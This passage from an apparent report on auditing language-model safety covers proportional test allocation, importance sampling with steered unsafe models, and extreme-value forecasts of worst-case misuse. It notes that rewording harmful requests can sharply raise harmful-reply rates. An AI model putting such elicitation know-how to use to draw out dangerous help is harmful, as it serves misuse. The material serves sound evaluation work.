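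Chen and Yu then showed that equal sizes are unnecessary. Chen, Tse and Yu (2001), in *Proportional sampling strategy*, review this work. If the number of tests in each subdomain is proportional to its size, partition testing is at least as likely as random testing to find a failure, wherever the failures are. A short argument shows why. Let w_i be subdomain i's share of all inputs. The chance that n proportional tests all pass is

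[(1 − θ_1)^w_1 · (1 − θ_2)^w_2 · … · (1 − θ_K)^w_K]^n

The expression in brackets is a weighted geometric mean of the pass rates. For random testing, the corresponding expression is their weighted arithmetic mean, 1 − θ. A geometric mean never exceeds the arithmetic mean with the same weights, so proportional tests are never more likely than random tests to miss every failure.

Chen and Yu also proved that no other allocation gives this guarantee for every program. In the invented census, for example, equal allocation can do worse than random testing. If failures occur only in cluster 1, in 1 per cent of its messages, the 100 tests there have a 63 per cent chance of finding one, while a thousand random tests would have a 98 per cent chance.

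The theorem assumes that subdomains do not overlap, that the tester selects inputs uniformly and knows nothing about where failures lie, and that all failures are equally important. A subdomain's size is its number of possible inputs, so applying the result to traffic requires treating each logged conversation as one input. An auditor searching for dangerous help violates at least the last assumption, because giving dangerous help is a worse failure than giving a wrong date. Chen and colleagues say that other allocations may be better than proportional sampling when the tester has information about likely failures.

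The guaranteed improvement can also be small. In an experiment on published programs with planted errors, researchers divided the inputs into as many equal parts as there were tests. This version of proportional sampling beat random testing by about 7.5 per cent on average and by 27 per cent at most.

Exact proportions are often impossible because each subdomain must get a whole number of tests. Chen and colleagues recommend giving each subdomain one test, then repeatedly adding a test wherever the sampling rate is lowest. In the invented census, cluster 10 would get one of the 1,000 tests, and that test would have a 5 per cent chance of revealing the cluster's failure. That is ten times the chance under random testing, but still far too low for an auditor worried about dangerous help.

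In 1993, Tsoukalas, Duran and Ntafos took the cost of failure into account by looking for the allocation of tests that gives the lowest upper limit on expected cost when every test passes. According to Chen and colleagues, the answer is to test each subdomain in proportion to its probability multiplied by the cost of a failure there. If a failure in cluster 10 cost 1,000 times as much as one elsewhere, cluster 10 would get about 91 of the 1,000 tests, and the chance of seeing its failure would be 99.1 per cent. In this example, weighting by both traffic and cost of failure gives the rare cluster nearly as many tests as equal weighting does, and the auditor can defend the reason for it.

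*A Statistical Assessment of Some Software Testing Strategies* (1998) argues that some earlier conclusions about the inefficiency of partition testing were incorrect. Gutjahr showed in 1999 that, if the subdomains' failure rates are uncertain but equal on average, partition testing can be up to K times as likely as random testing to find a failure, where K is the number of subdomains.

The original theorem does not automatically extend to other kinds of test. *PSALM* (2025) adapts it to metamorphic testing, which checks whether the results of related runs are consistent, for example whether two wordings of a question get the same answer. This suits language models because there is often no single correct reply to compare with. Like the original strategy, the adapted one is proven never to be worse than random selection.

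### When the same question gets different answers

Language models normally choose their words partly at random, so one safe reply to a message does not show that the next will be safe. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* tests five small open models on 313 harmful requests, none of which uses a trick to defeat the model's safety training. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most probable next token, it gave a harmful reply to 1.6 per cent of the requests. When it generated 10,000 random replies to each request, at least one was harmful for 74.0 per cent of requests. The same change raised the figure from 1.6 to 63.9 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B and from 0.3 to 17.9 per cent for Olmo-3-7B.

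The 74.0 per cent is a share of requests, and a request qualifies if just one of its 10,000 replies is harmful. If each qualifying request had exactly one harmful reply, about 0.007 per cent of all replies would be harmful. Quoting 74.0 per cent as the model's rate of harmful behaviour would therefore misstate its frequency.

Another model judged the replies, and its mistakes could inflate these figures. A judge that wrongly flagged one safe reply in 10,000 would flag at least one reply for 63 per cent of requests to a perfectly safe model. The Olmo result suggests the judge was more accurate than that. If its false-positive rate is the same for every model, that rate can't be much above 1 in 50,000, and most of the Llama result must be genuine.

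An auditor writing a coverage report should therefore be slow to label a cluster free of a behaviour. After m independent tests without a failure, the 95 per cent upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/m, or 3 per cent after 100 tests. A 3 per cent failure rate in cluster 10 would affect 3 in a million of all conversations, but the same rate in cluster 1 would affect 1.2 per cent of them. A cluster with no tests could have a failure rate as high as 100 per cent. Reporting "no failures in 100 tests" is more informative than reporting "absent", because readers can calculate the limit from it.

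The tests need to vary the messages as well as repeat them. In the same experiments, a language model rewrote 309 of the requests in 25 ways each without trying to make them more effective. Some rewrites changed the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated probability that Llama-3.1-8B would give a harmful reply was about 1 in 8 million for the original wording and 28 per cent for the most harmful rewrite. A hundred replies to one wording could therefore give a very misleading failure rate for the cluster.

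Ordinary sampling is too expensive for probabilities this small, so the researchers used importance sampling. They built an unsafe version of each model by adding a vector to its internal activity, a technique called steering, and sampled replies from that version. Each harmful reply then counts in proportion to how likely the original model was to produce it:

estimated probability = (1/k) · sum over k replies of h · (probability under the original model / probability under the unsafe version)

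Here h is 1 for a harmful reply and 0 for any other. Suppose 50 of 500 replies from the unsafe version are harmful, and it is 1,000 times as likely as the original model to produce each of those 50. Each harmful reply then has a weight of 1/1,000, so the estimated rate of harmful replies from the original model is 0.05/500, or 0.01 per cent. At that rate, 500 replies from the original model would include only 0.05 harmful ones on average.

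The method matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. As with the stratified estimator, the search concentrates on failures, and weighting the samples restores their true frequency. The method needs access to the model's parameters, so most outside auditors cannot use it on a commercial model. The experiments covered only single replies from models that do not reason at length before answering. The estimate could also be too low if the unsafe version of the model rarely produces one kind of harmful reply, because a few hundred samples may contain none of that kind.

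### Forecasting the worst case

Jones and colleagues address the related problem of predicting failures in a large deployment from a much smaller test. They start with each query's elicitation probability, the chance that one reply to it shows the behaviour. They expect the highest of these probabilities to grow predictably with the number of queries, n.

The method takes the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test and converts each probability p to a score, −log(−log p). Extreme value theory, which describes the largest values in big samples, suggests that the top score should rise linearly with log n, where n is the number of queries. The researchers fit this line and extend it to the size of the deployment. Along the line, −log p shrinks by a constant factor each time n grows tenfold. For example, if the worst of 100 queries has a probability of about 1 in 9 million and the worst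 of 1,000 has about 1 in 160,000, the forecast for the worst of 100,000 is about 1 in 850.

To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. They then used up to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. For most of these tests, they calculated the probability of one specific harmful sentence directly from the model, which takes much less computation than sampling replies.

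Misuse forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true value 86 per cent of the time. Across all settings, the figure was 72 per cent. The forecasts were too low 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. Underestimating is the more dangerous error because it makes a model look safer than it is.

The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72 per cent, the other 28 per cent must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. But Jones and colleagues note that the average errors were all below 0.02 when measured as differences in probability, so the large ratios presumably involve very small probabilities.

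They also tested whether the forecasts could help a tester with a fixed budget choose between many queries from a cheaper model and fewer from a better one. Following the forecasts led to the right choice in 63 per cent of cases, against 54 per cent for always making the more common choice. This rose to 79 per cent when the two options differed by more than a factor of 100. The gain is modest but useful, because a wrong choice matters most when the difference is large.

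Jones and colleagues wrote their queries to extract dangerous instructions, so the worst-case probability describes people making such attempts rather than traffic as a whole. To estimate how often failures occur in traffic, an auditor would still have to multiply a failure rate for those attempts by their share of conversations. The method also assumes that test and deployment queries come from the same source. Attackers who adapt to the model would break that assumption, and Jones and colleagues leave such changes to later work. They tested forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude, so using the method on a service with billions of queries would mean extrapolating well beyond the range they tested.

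### What to publish

A coverage report should give both C_0 and C_1, calculated on the same census, with enough detail for a reader to see what produced them. For method A, which found the four most common clusters in the invented census, the main entries could look like this.

| Item | Entry for method A |
|---|---|
| Count-weighted coverage | 4 of 10 clusters, 40% |
| Frequency-weighted coverage | 90% of sampled conversations |
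| Taxonomy | Ten clusters with written definitions, fixed before the audit; one level, no subclusters |
| Scoring rule | A cluster counts as found after one confirmed example |
| Clusters not found | Refusals (5%), invented facts (3%), dropped correct answers (1.5%), false claims of checks (0.4%), revealed instructions (0.09%), dangerous help (0.01%) |

The list of missing clusters should separate clusters the auditor tested without finding the behaviour from clusters nobody tested. The taxonomy entry should also state the sample's size and dates and which users it leaves out. If the clusters come from a hierarchy, giving both fractions at two levels would show how much they depend on the level of detail.

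For each cluster, the auditor should also publish the number of tests, the number of failures and the estimated traffic share. A reader given "100 tests, 5 failures, 0.01 per cent of traffic" can work out that the cluster contributes 5 failures per million uses overall, and won't mistake the failure rate in the auditor's concentrated search for the rate in ordinary use. The reader can also apply different weights if usage changes or if some failures matter more to them.

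A detailed list of gaps could help attackers, much as knowing Clio's value of k could help people hide abuse. A developer could publish only broad descriptions of the most dangerous missing clusters and give the full list to an independent auditor. The developer should still publish the number of these clusters and how much traffic they hold, so that readers can check C_0 and C_1.
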